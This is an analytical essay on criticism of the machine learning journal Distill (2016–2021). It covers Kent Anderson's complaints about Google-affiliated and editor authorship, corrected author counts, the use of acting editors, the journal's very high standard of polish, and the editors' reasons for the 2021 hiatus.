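# Criticism of the journal Distill: few articles, many lab authors and a very high standard of polish

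## What was Distill, and what was it trying to change?

Distill was an online scientific journal that ran from 2016 to 2021. It covered machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Its articles were web pages, often with interactive diagrams, and its editors asked for unusually high standards of writing and design. Many of the articles were about interpretability, research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained neural network.

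Critics also complained that the journal published too little, that most of its authors worked for the companies behind it, and that its editors published their own work in it. The main named critic is Kent Anderson, a publishing executive who wrote *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018) for The Scholarly Kitchen. Much of the other criticism is known only from the editors' own reports of it. How serious the complaints are depends partly on what the founders were trying to do, which they explained at some length.

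### Research debt

Chris Olah and Shan Carter both worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, when they started Distill. Olah's personal blog of deep learning explanations had more than two million reads, and university courses used some of the posts. On the day of the launch, Olah, who blogged as colah (2017), explained why he was moving his serious writing off that blog. He wrote that he felt insecure about his work. He thought his main contribution to the field was "knowing how to draw in addition to understanding machine learning", and explaining other people's discoveries felt secondary in an area called research. Others he talked to who did the same kind of work felt the same pressure to do something else.

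*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) turned this unease into a general argument. Programmers take on "technical debt" when they write software quickly in a way that causes trouble later. Olah and Carter argued that a research field builds up a similar debt when people publish results without digesting and explaining them, because everyone who comes afterwards spends hours puzzling them out.

The essay gives a rough formula for the argument. If N researchers all try to follow one another's work, each spends effort *a* writing up their own ideas, however many people read them, and effort *b* understanding each colleague. The total per person is roughly *a* + *b*N. Putting more effort into explaining lowers *b*, and because *b* is multiplied by N, the saving grows with the field. An extra hour of writing that saves each reader ten minutes saves an hour and a half in total in a group of ten,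 and more than 160 hours in a group of a thousand. Nobody in a large field really reads everybody because, according to the essay, people specialise to protect themselves from the effort, and the field breaks into pieces that cannot build on each other.

Bad prose causes only part of the debt. Explaining an idea well often means changing it, by finding a better notation or a picture that makes it obvious. Olah and Carter thought this could take as much effort and understanding as the discovery itself. A field therefore needs experts to do this work, whom they called research distillers, but there were almost none.

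Plenty of people wanted to do distillation, they wrote, but few did. In their view, colleagues did not regard the work as a real contribution to research, so an aspiring distiller had no career path and few role models. They considered and rejected a more cynical explanation, that researchers like their work to look difficult. They based their explanation on their own experience, and one of them conceded in a side note that he might not be cynical enough.

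### A journal as an adapter

Distill was founded to give explanatory and interactive machine learning work a venue. The field already had many conferences and journals, but Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, the launch announcement on Google's research blog, pointed out that none was dedicated to such work and that traditional venues could not carry interactive graphics. The founders reasoned that work without a venue does not count as an academic contribution, so people who do it cannot draw on the support academia gives its members, and they either stop or do it in their spare time. Some got around this by writing a conventional paper about the unconventional work. Distill's overview page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, criticizes these "proxy papers" for multiplying the effort.

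A journal could change this by accepting the interactive article itself, while looking to a university like any other journal. Authors would get enough credit to justify the time, and more such work would appear. Looking back in *Distill Hiatus*, Distill's editorial team (2021) described the journal as an "adapter" between traditional and online publishing.

Much of the founders' practical work went into getting Distill's articles recognized as academic publications. They obtained an ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical, and gave articles DOIs, the permanent identifiers that scholars use in citations. They also made sure that Google Scholar would index the articles. Nielsen (2017) wrote in *Distill*, a launch post for the startup investor Y Combinator, that this would help authors receive academic credit. For the same purpose, Distill's publishing guide barred work substantially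 similar to something already published elsewhere, since the editors did not want anyone to mistake a Distill article for the blog post that accompanies a "real" paper.

Anderson, in The Scholarly Kitchen, was unimpressed by the ISSN, which he called a clerical step that thousands of journals and magazines complete. He was right, and his point bears on the weakest part of the theory. Registering a journal, which anyone can do, doesn't ensure that a hiring committee will give weight to an article in it.

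Olah's second reason for wanting a journal was collaboration. On a personal blog, most of the credit goes to the owner, and a company's blog excludes people who work elsewhere. Olah presented Distill as neutral ground, with the authors and their affiliations at the top of the page and the journal itself less prominent.

### The launch and the backers

Distill's first article, *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (Olah and Carter, 2016), is dated September 8, 2016, and three more followed before the end of the year. The journal did not formally launch until March 20, 2017. Anderson found the gap odd. Distill's editors (2018) explained in *Distill Update 2018* that they had run Distill informally for several months before calling it a journal.

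Google, OpenAI, DeepMind (the AI laboratory that shares a parent company with Google) and Y Combinator all announced Distill's launch on the same day. Olah and Carter were the founding editors. The editors were unpaid volunteers. The outside money mentioned in the announcements went to a prize for clear explanation, open to work published in any venue. Brockman and Karpathy (2017), in *Distill*, wrote for OpenAI that Greg Brockman was helping to fund the prize, and Mohamed and King (2017), in *Distill*, named DeepMind as a sponsor. Olah put in $25,000 himself.

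The prize drew 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long. In August 2018 the editors admitted that they had no good process for judging such material and had not yet made an award.

Distill also had a steering committee of well-known people from machine learning and data graphics. Its members included Michael Nielsen of YC Research (Y Combinator's research arm), Andrej Karpathy of OpenAI and Shakir Mohamed of DeepMind. Packt, a technical publisher, also named Mike Bostock, who created the graphics library D3, and Amanda Cox, a data journalist at the New York Times. It is less clear how much the committee directed the journal. Carter and Olah wrote that it led Distill, while Nielsen described it as supporting the two editors, whom he credited with the vision and the execution. Nielsen's description seems closer to practice, because the only concrete job the editors later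 mentioned was finding an independent person to handle an article when they had a conflict of interest. They thanked one member, the machine learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, for his patience in helping with this.

### What Distill accepted, and how it reviewed

The publishing guide describes four kinds of article. Research articles reported new results. Expository articles explained or reviewed existing results, and the editors said they especially wanted explanations that readers could explore. Commentary covered non-technical essays, with *Research Debt* as the example. The last category covered datasets, tools and anything more unusual, if the authors talked to the editors first. There was no word limit, though the guide warns that "rambling is an easy failure mode".

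Reviewers judged whether an article advanced the research community's discussion, communicated outstandingly well, and had scientific integrity. Integrity included being open about weaknesses and making sure that broad claims matched the results. The requirement for outstanding communication set Distill apart, and the editors acknowledged that they would have to turn away good articles that another journal might publish.

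Review took place on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. An author put the article in a GitHub repository, a folder that records every change, and could keep it private at first. An editor spent one to four weeks deciding whether the article looked like a fit. Outside reviewers then had one to three months to post their criticisms as "issues", the discussion pages programmers use to report bugs. When the article was published, the repository and the reviews became public. Readers could still raise issues after that, and if an author ignored a serious one, the editors could display it in the article's margin. In the early days, before this procedure was settled, the editors reviewed articles informally, without a written policy.

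### What an interactive diagram can do

Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, was one of the articles that the editors most liked to point to. It concerns a standard trick for training neural networks. Training means adjusting a long list of numbers, *w*, until the model's error, *f*, is small. The basic method, gradient descent, takes repeated steps downhill:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − α∇f(wₖ)

Here ∇f points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Momentum adds a memory of earlier steps:

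zₖ₊₁ = βzₖ + ∇f(wₖ)

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αzₖ₊₁

Momentum reduces to plain gradient descent when β is zero, and as β approaches one, old steps keep affecting new ones for a long time. Textbooks often compare the result to a heavy ball rolling down a hill. Gabriel Goh objected that this comparison, though not wrong, leaves too much unexplained, such as why momentum permits larger steps and creates oscillations of its own.

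Goh used a bowl-shaped error surface, where the problem splits into separate directions, each with its own curvature λ. Every step of gradient descent with step size α multiplies the remaining error in a direction by 1 − αλ. When α is small, the error shrinks quickly in steep directions and slowly in shallow ones. A larger α speeds up the shallow directions, but the steep ones begin to overshoot, and once αλ passes 2, their error grows without limit. One diagram shows three directions, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, above a slider for α. The reader can drag the slider, watch the three errors shrink at different speeds, and look for the best compromise before the text derives it.

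Later, the article shows the same three directions again with a second slider, for β. The rate of convergence now depends on κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, which is 100 in this example. At its best setting, gradient descent multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step, so about 98 per cent of it remains. Momentum replaces κ in this formula with its square root, so in the long run only about 82 per cent remains after each step.

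A PDF could print both formulas and a few curves at settings the author had picked, but readers couldn't try other settings. The editors also thought the diagram conveyed the informal intuition that teachers share at a whiteboard but papers usually omit. They reported that building it showed Goh where his own thinking was incomplete, because momentum evened out the differences between directions in ways that surprised him. That supports the founders' belief that explaining is part of finding out, but it is a single case, and the editors were hardly detached, since Goh's acknowledgements credit Carter with completely redesigning many of the interactive parts and Olah with advice at every level of detail.

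The acknowledgements also show how the review system worked. An anonymous reviewer found two significant errors in the manuscript, and readers sent corrections through GitHub, including one for a mistake in an equation.

Some later articles also linked their diagrams to notebooks, web pages where readers can run and change the underlying code. By August 2018 more than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3 per cent of those who saw the articles.

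### The size of the catalogue

Distill's home page has 32 entries. Two are editorials about the journal, which leaves 30 articles in six calendar years. They range from a guide to t-SNE (a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat page) to an essay on why AI safety needs social scientists. One entry collects six comments on a disputed paper about adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), with replies from the paper's authors.

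The number of articles depends on how one counts threads, a format the editors introduced in 2020. A thread gathered a series of short articles and comments on one subject, and the home page shows each of the two threads as one entry. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues, 2020) opened the Circuits thread, in which researchers examined a single image-recognition network piece by piece. The other thread covered self-organising systems. ML Anthology, an online index of papers, gives the same numbers as the home page for 2016 to 2019. Its lists for 2020 and 2021 are longer because they include the pieces inside the threads, nine in Circuits and four in the other.

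| Year | Articles on the home page | Short pieces inside threads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2017 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2018 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2020 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 2021 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| All years | 30 | 13 | 43 |

Either total is small for a journal. Distill published little in its early years, and when Anderson wrote in June 2018, it had published one article that year. Output then rose, and more than half of everything it published, counting the thread pieces, dates from 2020 and 2021. The editors announced a hiatus on July 2, 2021, and the journal published its last two articles, both on graph neural networks, that September.

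## Was Distill dominated by Google and OpenAI authors?

A few prolific people can write much of what a small journal publishes. Kent Anderson thought this was true of Distill, and that one company employed nearly all of those people. Distill had ten articles when he wrote about the journal for The Scholarly Kitchen in June 2018. Anderson had been the publisher of Science and the publishing director of the New England Journal of Medicine, and he held Distill to the standards of journals like those.

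### Anderson's case

Anderson counted 26 authors, 21 of whom worked for Google: 16 at Google Brain, three at Google Cloud and two elsewhere in the company. One of the remaining five, Michael Nielsen, sat on Distill's steering committee. By the same count, 12 of the 26 authors had been editors of the journal, and every editor worked at Google Brain.

Anderson also looked for the organization behind Distill, which Olah and Carter had called independent. He found no taxpayer ID or similar filing for the journal or for its nominal publisher, the Distill Working Group. Google owned the web domain, and one author had called the journal "Google Distill" in an admiring blog post. Anderson emailed the editors and a member of the steering committee to ask why they had started it, but nobody replied. He liked some of Distill, particularly its peer review on GitHub, but wrote that it was tempting to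 dismiss it as a "corporate vanity journal".

The argument behind these details is that readers can trust an acceptance more when the person who made the decision had nothing to gain from it. They have less reason to trust it if the author, the editor and the owner all belong to the same company. This argument doesn't depend on Distill having made a bad decision, and Anderson didn't name any published article as weak or as favouring Google's products.

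A reader objected in the comments that IBM and Bell Labs had also published journals. Anderson replied that those journals carried the companies' names, and that if Distill was Google's house journal, Google should label it as one. This is a better complaint than the one about vanity, because a label is easy to add and lets readers judge the articles with that connection in mind. Distill printed the authors' employers at the top of each article, but readers could not tell from this who owned the journal.

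Another commenter gave an example of why ownership can matter. While trying to help an author who had accused a technology company's house journal of plagiarism, the commenter found no contact information, no publication dates and nobody at the company who cared. Distill did much better, with dated articles, public reviews and a place to report errors, but someone with a complaint about the editors themselves would not have known where to send it.

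### Did Google hide its role?

Anderson also guessed at why Google made no claim to Distill. He argued that publishers carry legal liabilities that internet platforms avoid, so Google had a reason not to acknowledge a journal as its own. In the article he offered this only as a possible explanation, but in the comments he wrote more firmly that a journal with Google's name on it would compromise the company's legal status as a platform.

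He had no direct evidence for this, and it doesn't fit well with Google's behaviour. Google announced Distill on its research blog and lists Distill articles among its own publications. One of these is *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), which explains why images made by neural networks often contain a faint checkerboard pattern. Google was already publishing its researchers' work under its own name on that blog, so a journal with ten articles would have added little to any risk Google faced.

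Anderson also said the reason for founding the journal was unclear, although the founders had explained it in *Research Debt*, one of the ten articles he had counted. The emails may have gone unanswered simply because the editors were volunteers with other jobs.

Neither the editors' 2018 update nor their 2021 hiatus editorial addressed who owned Distill or whether the Distill Working Group legally existed.

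### What the 26 authors were

Anderson's 12 editors were three people, each counted once for every article they had co-written. As he noted in brackets, Olah had co-written six, Carter five and Arvind Satyanarayan one. But he called each of these authorships an author, and later used the figure as if it referred to people. With nearly half the authors serving as editors, he wrote, it was hard to see how Distill could award its prize fairly. In fact, three of the authors were editors, and the prize was open to work from any venue.

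Anderson's total is also two short. Distill's home page lists 28 authorships for the same ten articles, by 15 people. The five outside Google include Awni Hannun, who was at Stanford, Nielsen, who was at YC Research, and Vincent Dumoulin, whose affiliation Odena and colleagues gave as the Université de Montréal. That leaves Gabriel Goh and Katherine Ye, since sources from the time place the other ten people at Google. For instance, Ian Johnson's three articles would account for Anderson's three Google Cloud authors, because FlowingData's *handwriting with a neural network* (2016) credited one of those articles to a team from Google Brain and Google Cloud. The two authorships Anderson missed therefore seem to have been Google ones.

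| What is counted in the first ten articles | Total | From Google | By editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorships, by Anderson's count | 26 | 21 (81%) | 12 (46%) |
| Authorships, from the home page | 28 | 23 (82%) | 12 (43%) |
| People | 15 | 10 (67%) | 3 (20%) |
| Articles with at least one such author | 10 | 8 (80%) | 7 (70%) |

Counting authorships shows a group's share of the writing credit, and Anderson's error makes almost no difference to that share. To see how many different researchers the journal had attracted, we have to count people instead. The editors were a fifth of the authors by that count, which sounds much less alarming than "nearly 50%".

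The row for articles is the most useful for judging conflicts of interest, because editors decide on articles, not on authors. It is also the worst for Distill. At least one of the two founding editors was an author on seven of the first ten articles, though Anderson didn't use this figure. Satyanarayan's single article is already among the seven, because Olah and Carter were both co-authors. According to Anderson, Satyanarayan became an editor two months after it appeared.

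### The other twenty articles

Two more articles appeared in July 2018, both with authors from Google. Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018), who included Olah, all gave Google as their affiliation. Google lists the other, *Feature-wise transformations* (Dumoulin, Perez, Schucher and colleagues, 2018), among its publications, which implies that at least one of its authors worked there. Ten of the first twelve articles therefore had a Google author. The exceptions are Goh's article on momentum and Hannun's *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (2017), a guide to a method for training speech recognition systems when nobody has marked which part of the recording matches which letter.

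Olah or Carter was an author of eight of those twelve articles and five of the 18 that followed, a fall from two thirds to a little over a quarter. For the whole catalogue, the figure is 13 out of 30, and Olah was an author of 12 of those. Others had joined the editorial team by 2021, when Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the hiatus editorial. Counting all four as editors adds only one of the later articles, the thread on self-organising systems, which Greydanus co-wrote.

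These figures somewhat overstate the change because they count the whole Circuits thread, written by a group that included both founders, as one article.

The list of authors also widened. Ten of the 18 later articles have no author who had written for any of the first 12. They include introductions to Gaussian processes (a statistical method for fitting curves while tracking uncertainty) and Bayesian optimisation (a way of choosing which settings to try next when each trial is slow or expensive), and an article on the Grand Tour, a technique for viewing high-dimensional data by rotating it. New authors could still work for Google or OpenAI, so this count doesn't measure how much of the journal those companies' employees wrote.

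### From Google to OpenAI

By March 2020 the founders had changed employers. *Zoom In*, the first Circuits article, lists six authors, all at OpenAI. Olah, Carter and Ludwig Schubert had published in Distill while at Google Brain. Goh, an outsider in 2017, was now their colleague.

Anderson's complaint was about Google. He mentioned OpenAI as a participant in the project but didn't count its authors, and there were few of them by June 2018. The critics the editors described in 2021 objected to articles by editors, whoever employed them. Neither Anderson nor those critics complained that Google and OpenAI together dominated Distill, though that is a reasonable extension of Anderson's complaint.

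The move counts against the idea that Distill was a Google house journal. If Google had run it as one, it would presumably have kept the journal when the founders left, or at least not let them fill it with a competitor's research. Instead, Olah continued to help edit Distill, and the Circuits work appeared there under OpenAI's name. The journal seems to have moved with a group of collaborators from one company to another. Anderson was right that the circle was narrow, but an interest in explanation and interpretability linked its members at least as much as an employer did.

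### Does it matter if the articles are good?

Anderson had advised Distill to separate itself from Google and to add an editorial board and a layer of management if it wanted to be a true academic journal. Stephen Downes, a Canadian blogger on knowledge and learning, replied that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publications needed to adapt instead. He called The Scholarly Kitchen, where Anderson was writing, largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, so he wasn't surprised that Anderson disliked a journal that operated without them.

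There is some support for this. In August 2018 Distill's editors reported that its papers averaged 23 citations each, which they calculated would have put it in the top 2 per cent of indexed journals. They added that the comparison was somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very few papers can more easily publish mostly influential ones.

Even so, Downes answered only part of the criticism. He showed that Distill could do without the layer of management Anderson recommended, but that was probably the weakest of Anderson's recommendations. He didn't discuss editors who publish in their own journal, and he accepted without comment that Google published Distill, the relationship Anderson wanted acknowledged. Researchers can admire and cite an article without knowing whether the journal would have rejected a worse one by the same people.

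### Acting editors

Distill's 2018 update, published two months after Anderson's article, addressed conflicts of interest without mentioning him. The editors wrote that few people wanted to write or edit this kind of article, and that many of those who did knew each other. When the regular editors had a conflict, they brought in an independent acting editor to handle the article. They had needed acting editors so often that they wanted a procedure that bypassed the steering committee. They considered the problem typical of a young field and expected it to shrink as the editorial team grew.

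The acknowledgements of three articles co-written by Olah show the arrangement in use. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), about generating images that show what parts of a neural network respond to, thanks Ian Goodfellow for taking over the review and says the authors couldn't have published without him. Justin Gilmer was the acting editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), which combined such images with other techniques, and he also handled the review of *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev and colleagues, July 2018). Each article had three outside reviewers, some of them named.

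This is a real safeguard. Olah did not decide whether to accept Olah's own work, and readers could see who had stepped in.

The acting editors, however, had ties to Distill and its contributors. Goodfellow sat on Distill's steering committee, and he and Olah both co-wrote the paper introducing TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, though that paper has 40 authors, so the connection may have been slight. Gilmer had recently written an interpretability paper with Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote Distill's second article, *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016). Wattenberg also gave detailed feedback on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. These ties don't suggest that Goodfellow or Gilmer was lenient, but they do suggest that an "independent" editor was someone who hadn't worked on the article but could still belong to the same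 circle.

The editors' roles could overlap even when neither of them was an author. *Feature-wise transformations* thanks Olah and Carter for their generous time and advice, and names Olah as one of its three reviewers. Dumoulin, its first author, had written the checkerboard article with Olah less than two years earlier. Anyone who read to the end of the article could learn all this, which is more than most journals disclose about their reviewers. But an editor who has advised on an article and recently published with one of its authors is a poor choice of reviewer, and acting editors were supposed to prevent conflicts like this.

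### The defence of editor articles

By 2021 the editors no longer treated the problem as one the journal would outgrow. In the hiatus editorial they reported that people sometimes cited articles by editors as a sign of corruption and saw Distill as a way to promote its staff. The editors didn't name these critics, but wrote that they could see why publishing such articles might look dubious, even when someone at arm's length made the decision.

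The editors still thought that their own articles were one of the good things about Distill. They had volunteered because they loved making explanations and interactive diagrams, so they naturally made some of the best-developed ones, and each took immense effort. Judging by the size of the readership and the informal comments they received, they suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing.

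They also described two ways a person could end up on both lists. Sometimes an author of a Distill article later became an editor, as Satyanarayan did. Sometimes an editor helped so much with a submission that the authors offered to add the editor's name. That credit would have been fair, but an editor who accepted it could no longer make an independent decision about the article. A high count of articles by editors can therefore partly reflect editors helping other people rather than promoting themselves. The editors gave no figures for how often authors became editors or editors became coauthors in these ways.

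In its defence, Distill said it had avoided publishing several articles by its editors that the team believed would be valuable to readers, because of how it would look. If so, the criticism kept articles from readers, and the count of 13 articles by the founders understates how much the editors wanted to publish. Appearances also influenced what Distill published, though in the opposite direction from the one the critics feared. The editors did not identify the articles, so outsiders cannot judge what was lost.

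This is a fairly convincing answer to the charge of corruption. People running a journal to promote themselves do not usually hold back their own work, and the named acting editors are further evidence of good faith. The silent, happy readers may well have existed, but they are weaker evidence because they could tell only whether they liked an article, not whether the journal had judged it fairly.

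Appointing an acting editor does less to answer the charge of narrowness. An acting editor can stop Olah from accepting a bad article of his own, but can't help when subjects never come up because everyone involved finds the same things interesting, or when a researcher elsewhere sees the list of authors and decides not to submit. The published articles can't show whether outsiders rarely submitted work or the editors turned it away. The editors, the only people in a position to know, described a small pool of authors, which supports the first explanation.

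The journal needed authors and editors from outside Google and OpenAI. The ten later articles by newcomers were real progress on authorship. As for editors, the 2018 update presented Satyanarayan as the first step towards a larger team, and as someone from the data visualization and human-computer interaction communities. This broadened the journal's expertise, but the new editor was a visiting researcher at Google Brain, as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) had written that March in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a post on Google's research blog.

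## Was the standard of polish too high to sustain?

Distill articles took so long to make that few people could have written them often. In the journal's publishing guide, the editors advised authors to ask whether they and their collaborators would put in whatever time an outstanding article needed. They warned that writing and illustrating one often took 100 hours or more, which is at least two and a half working weeks.

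Distill's editors also worked on articles unpaid, on top of their research jobs. They helped authors design diagrams, improve their prose and decide how to present the science. In the 2018 update, the editors reported that the mentoring they were attempting could take 20 to 80 hours per article. In the hiatus editorial, they said they had spent more than 50 hours helping with each of some early articles.

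At 50 hours each, mentoring the first 12 articles would have taken 600 hours, or 15 working weeks. The real figure was probably lower, because one of the founders was an author of eight of the articles and wouldn't have needed a mentor. But the founders had to write their own articles to the same standard. They also helped with submissions that Distill never published, and the editors gave no figures for those.

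### One author's experience

In a 2020 blog post, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, Sam Greydanus described writing a Distill article of the same name, about how a program learns to estimate the rewards that a situation will lead to. Greydanus, who later helped draft the hiatus editorial, reread a textbook, watched a course of recorded lectures and did a lot of work at a whiteboard, and a couple of times deleted the whole draft and started again. Olah and other editors spent a lot of time teaching the skills the article needed.

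In a post, Greydanus advised other authors to allow about twice as long for both writing and review as they would for a conference paper. Greydanus found the work sometimes "frustrating and painful", but thought it made for better researchers and recommended it. An author who gave up halfway would have been less likely to write such a post, so it is better evidence of the effort required than of how most authors felt.

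### The 2018 defence of a small journal

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers, and the editors had discussed whether to change their standards. They decided it was fine to remain a small, "bespoke" journal as long as the articles were outstanding. They argued that Distill's main job was to make unusual kinds of research respectable and to show what was possible, and that the quality of its articles mattered more for this than the number.

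Distill's readership was impressive, with more than a million readers and 2.9 million views. The average of 23 citations per paper is harder to interpret, partly because of the editors' own caveat about small journals. An average over 12 papers can also depend heavily on one or two popular ones, and the editors didn't give the individual counts.

Distill's readership shows that many people wanted clear explanations of machine learning, but not that the explanations had to be as polished as Distill's. Olah's personal blog had already attracted many readers without a team of editors.

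The argument about quality also fits some of the founders' aims better than others. A dozen excellent articles can show what an interactive paper looks like, but they can't do much about research debt in a field as large as machine learning, where the backlog of badly explained results grows every week.

The editors themselves also worried that their expectations might encourage authors to keep results back until the work was very mature, which might be bad for the field. They hoped to publish more short articles on narrow topics, and the threads that began in 2020 gave authors a way to publish them.

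### The prize and the slow reviews

The editors also had trouble applying their standards outside the articles they edited. Distill's overview page advertised prizes of $10,000 for outstanding work in communicating ideas. In 2018, the editors partly blamed their own perfectionism for not having awarded one, and they hoped to finish by Thanksgiving. Three years later, they didn't mention the prize in the hiatus editorial.

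Anyone would have found it hard to judge the lecture series among the entries quickly. Even so, the prize suggests that editing time was only part of the problem. The editors also found it hard to decide when they had looked at something carefully enough.

In 2018 the editors admitted that review had been "slow and indecisive" for some authors. The editors had far more work than they could handle, and some had conflicting roles, helping an author while also having to rule on that author's article.

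To fix this, the editors dropped the policy of mentoring authors. According to the publishing guide, Distill would now consider only complete articles and judge them as submitted. The editors also planned to recruit more colleagues and find ways to help many authors at once.

This was a sensible reform, and Distill published more afterwards, but it didn't solve the editors' problems. In 2021 they wrote that they had generally cut back on mentoring but each article still required significant work. Reviews had become much slower and more like those of an ordinary journal, and the editors were no longer sure that their reviews were worth the time they took from authors.

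### Why the editors gave up on the journal

Exhaustion was one reason for the hiatus. The editors had also stopped believing their founding theory, that academic credit from a journal would lead people to make more interactive articles.

One reason the editors gave was that the more open-minded institutions seemed to take a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even if a journal had published it. The other was that they no longer thought the lack of a venue was the main obstacle for authors. They saw the effort, and the need for people good at both science and design, as bigger obstacles.

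This is the editors' informed impression, and they offered no survey of hiring committees or count of submissions to support it. Greydanus's estimate is consistent with it, though. If a Distill article takes twice as long as a conference paper, an author whose department treats the two as equal gets half as much credit for each hour of work. So even if the founders' plan had succeeded completely, most researchers might still have been better off writing conference papers.

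Distill's editors still thought the journal had done a lot of good. They traced its influence to four things, none of which requires accepting or rejecting papers: mentoring, a web page template other authors could use, excellent articles by people involved in the journal, and the encouragement and community it gave authors.

Mentoring was the largest part of the work, and the editors came to think that a journal was a poor way to provide it. A mentor is most useful early in a project, to someone with similar interests, and can take on only a few people at a time. But an editor works with whoever submits, usually after the author has settled the foundations of the article, so the best advice may come too late. Many authors also hadn't realised how much work remained when they submitted.

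The editor also had to champion the author and then decide whether to publish the article, which both sides found difficult. After 50 hours of work on someone's article, an editor can hardly judge it as a stranger would, and a rejection wastes both people's time. Another editor could make the decision, but a mentor who became a coauthor still added to the number of articles by editors.

### Burnout

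After several volunteers burned out, the editors came to think that the way they had set up the journal was partly to blame. They said their goals conflicted, since they wanted to mentor people they might have to reject, and to write articles themselves while running an independent venue. They also said their goals were unachievable, as they constantly felt they were falling short and had never settled how much they owed to an author who submitted something.

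The editors compared helping with an early article to writing a short one of their own, except that nobody saw their help. Olah and Carter, who founded the journal, had wanted researchers to get credit for making other people's ideas clear, but the journal depended on editors who got little credit for doing so.

### Why not lower the standard, or hand it over?

The editors could have kept Distill going with less editing, but they thought this would dilute the journal and that it was better to preserve it as it was. They also feared that a half-hearted Distill could do harm. People often cited it as a model for machine learning journals, although the editors no longer believed in that model, and its existence might discourage someone else from starting a better journal.

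Distill's editors also considered looking for successors. But they thought much of the journal's value lay in showing a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" of scientific publishing, and they felt protective of it. Instead, they invited others to use the journal's template.

This is understandable, but it made things harder for anyone who wanted to continue the work. A new team could copy the design of the pages, but it would have to build its own readership and reputation. The editors had spent years on those, and on the indexing and identifiers that made Distill look like a journal to a university. If they were right that a journal's name makes little difference to institutions, a new team lost less than it might seem, though it would still have had to find its own readers.

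### The case for self-publication

The editors now recommended that authors self-publish most articles, either on a dedicated website or on a server like arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. They imagined a "Distill Arxiv" that would accept interactive articles as well as PDFs.

The editors thought a one-off website could be as neutral a venue as a journal. They pointed to an article about world models that David Ha and collaborators had published using the Distill template, on a page that belonged to no single author or employer.

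The editors also thought authors often got better criticism before they submitted a paper than afterwards. An author who asks colleagues for comments has a strong incentive to organise this quickly, and the colleagues want to help someone they know. In formal review, the author has the most at stake but little control, and the reviewers are often badly overworked. From their experience with Distill's discussion articles, the editors were convinced that reviewers would put in vastly more effort when they felt a paper mattered to the community, so they suggested concentrating review on important or controversial papers.

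The editors acknowledged that journal review can catch errors, save readers' time, give junior researchers feedback and, when it is double-blind, perhaps make decisions fairer. They doubted that it did these things efficiently. Still, informal review works best for people who already have knowledgeable friends. The editors said they wanted to help junior researchers in better ways but didn't propose a replacement.

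The argument has a bigger gap. Self-publication reduces the editors' workload, but if effort and rare skills kept people from writing these articles, it doesn't remove that obstacle. The author still has to spend the 100 hours, and no longer has an editor to contribute another 50.

### Was it the standard, the staffing or the tools?

One commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism (the attempt to work out how to do the most good), drew a different lesson from the hiatus editorial. The commenter thought Distill had set its standards of communication far too high, and suggested starting from a notebook of runnable code, turning it into a web page automatically and tidying it up a little. The writing might be mediocre and the diagrams ugly, but the commenter thought the result would still be better than a PDF in many cases.

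If Distill's standard of polish was too high to sustain, a journal with lower standards should attract many more articles, and readers should still find them more useful than ordinary papers. Distill's rise in output after 2018 loosely fits this, but the editors had cut back on mentoring without lowering the standard for acceptance, and they were recruiting new colleagues at the same time. Anyone can also put a plain notebook online without a journal.

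In another EA Forum discussion, *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety*, participants disagreed about staffing. One commenter thought 50 hours of a senior editor's time per draft was "pretty wild" and that a funder could fix the problem by hiring junior or mid-level machine learning practitioners, visualization designers and web engineers to do much of the work.

The reply came from a commenter who had cited the hiatus editorial as a warning about how hard journals are to run. The commenter believed the editors that the hours were necessary, but thought Distill needed at least two full-time editors who shared its aims. They expected part-time editors who delegated to junior staff to burn out soon, because for the first six months or so, training people without the same taste would take more work than doing the job themselves. The commenter later decided this had been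 too negative and would still be excited to see someone fund another attempt.

The second commenter had the stronger argument. The editors' complaint was about judgement as much as labour, and junior staff would have needed mentors of their own. Two full-time editors could also have divided the work, so that one helped an author and the other decided on the article. A salary alone would not have removed the conflict between those roles, but it would have given the editors time to manage it. The standard was too high for a few volunteers with research jobs, but nobody tested whether a paid staff could have sustained it.

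In *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), Hamidah Oderinwale put more of the blame on how Distill's articles were produced. Oderinwale wrote that each one required a visualization expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, and that the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy. Oderinwale proposed contributions from a wider community, grants and academic credit from institutions, and a stock of interactive explanations that authors could embed in their own articles.

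On this view, each article should take fewer hours as the stock of parts grows. An author who needs to explain a common method could borrow a working diagram and adapt the text around it. The community contributions look less promising on Oderinwale's own evidence, since most of the research papers on alphaXiv, a site that lets readers comment on them, have no comments.

How much time reusable parts would save depends on what took the time. Greydanus made the diagrams and programmed the demonstrations without specialists, but also threw away whole drafts while working out what to explain. Reusable parts would have helped with the programming but not with the drafts. They might have helped more with Goh's article on momentum, since Carter completely redesigned many of its interactive parts.

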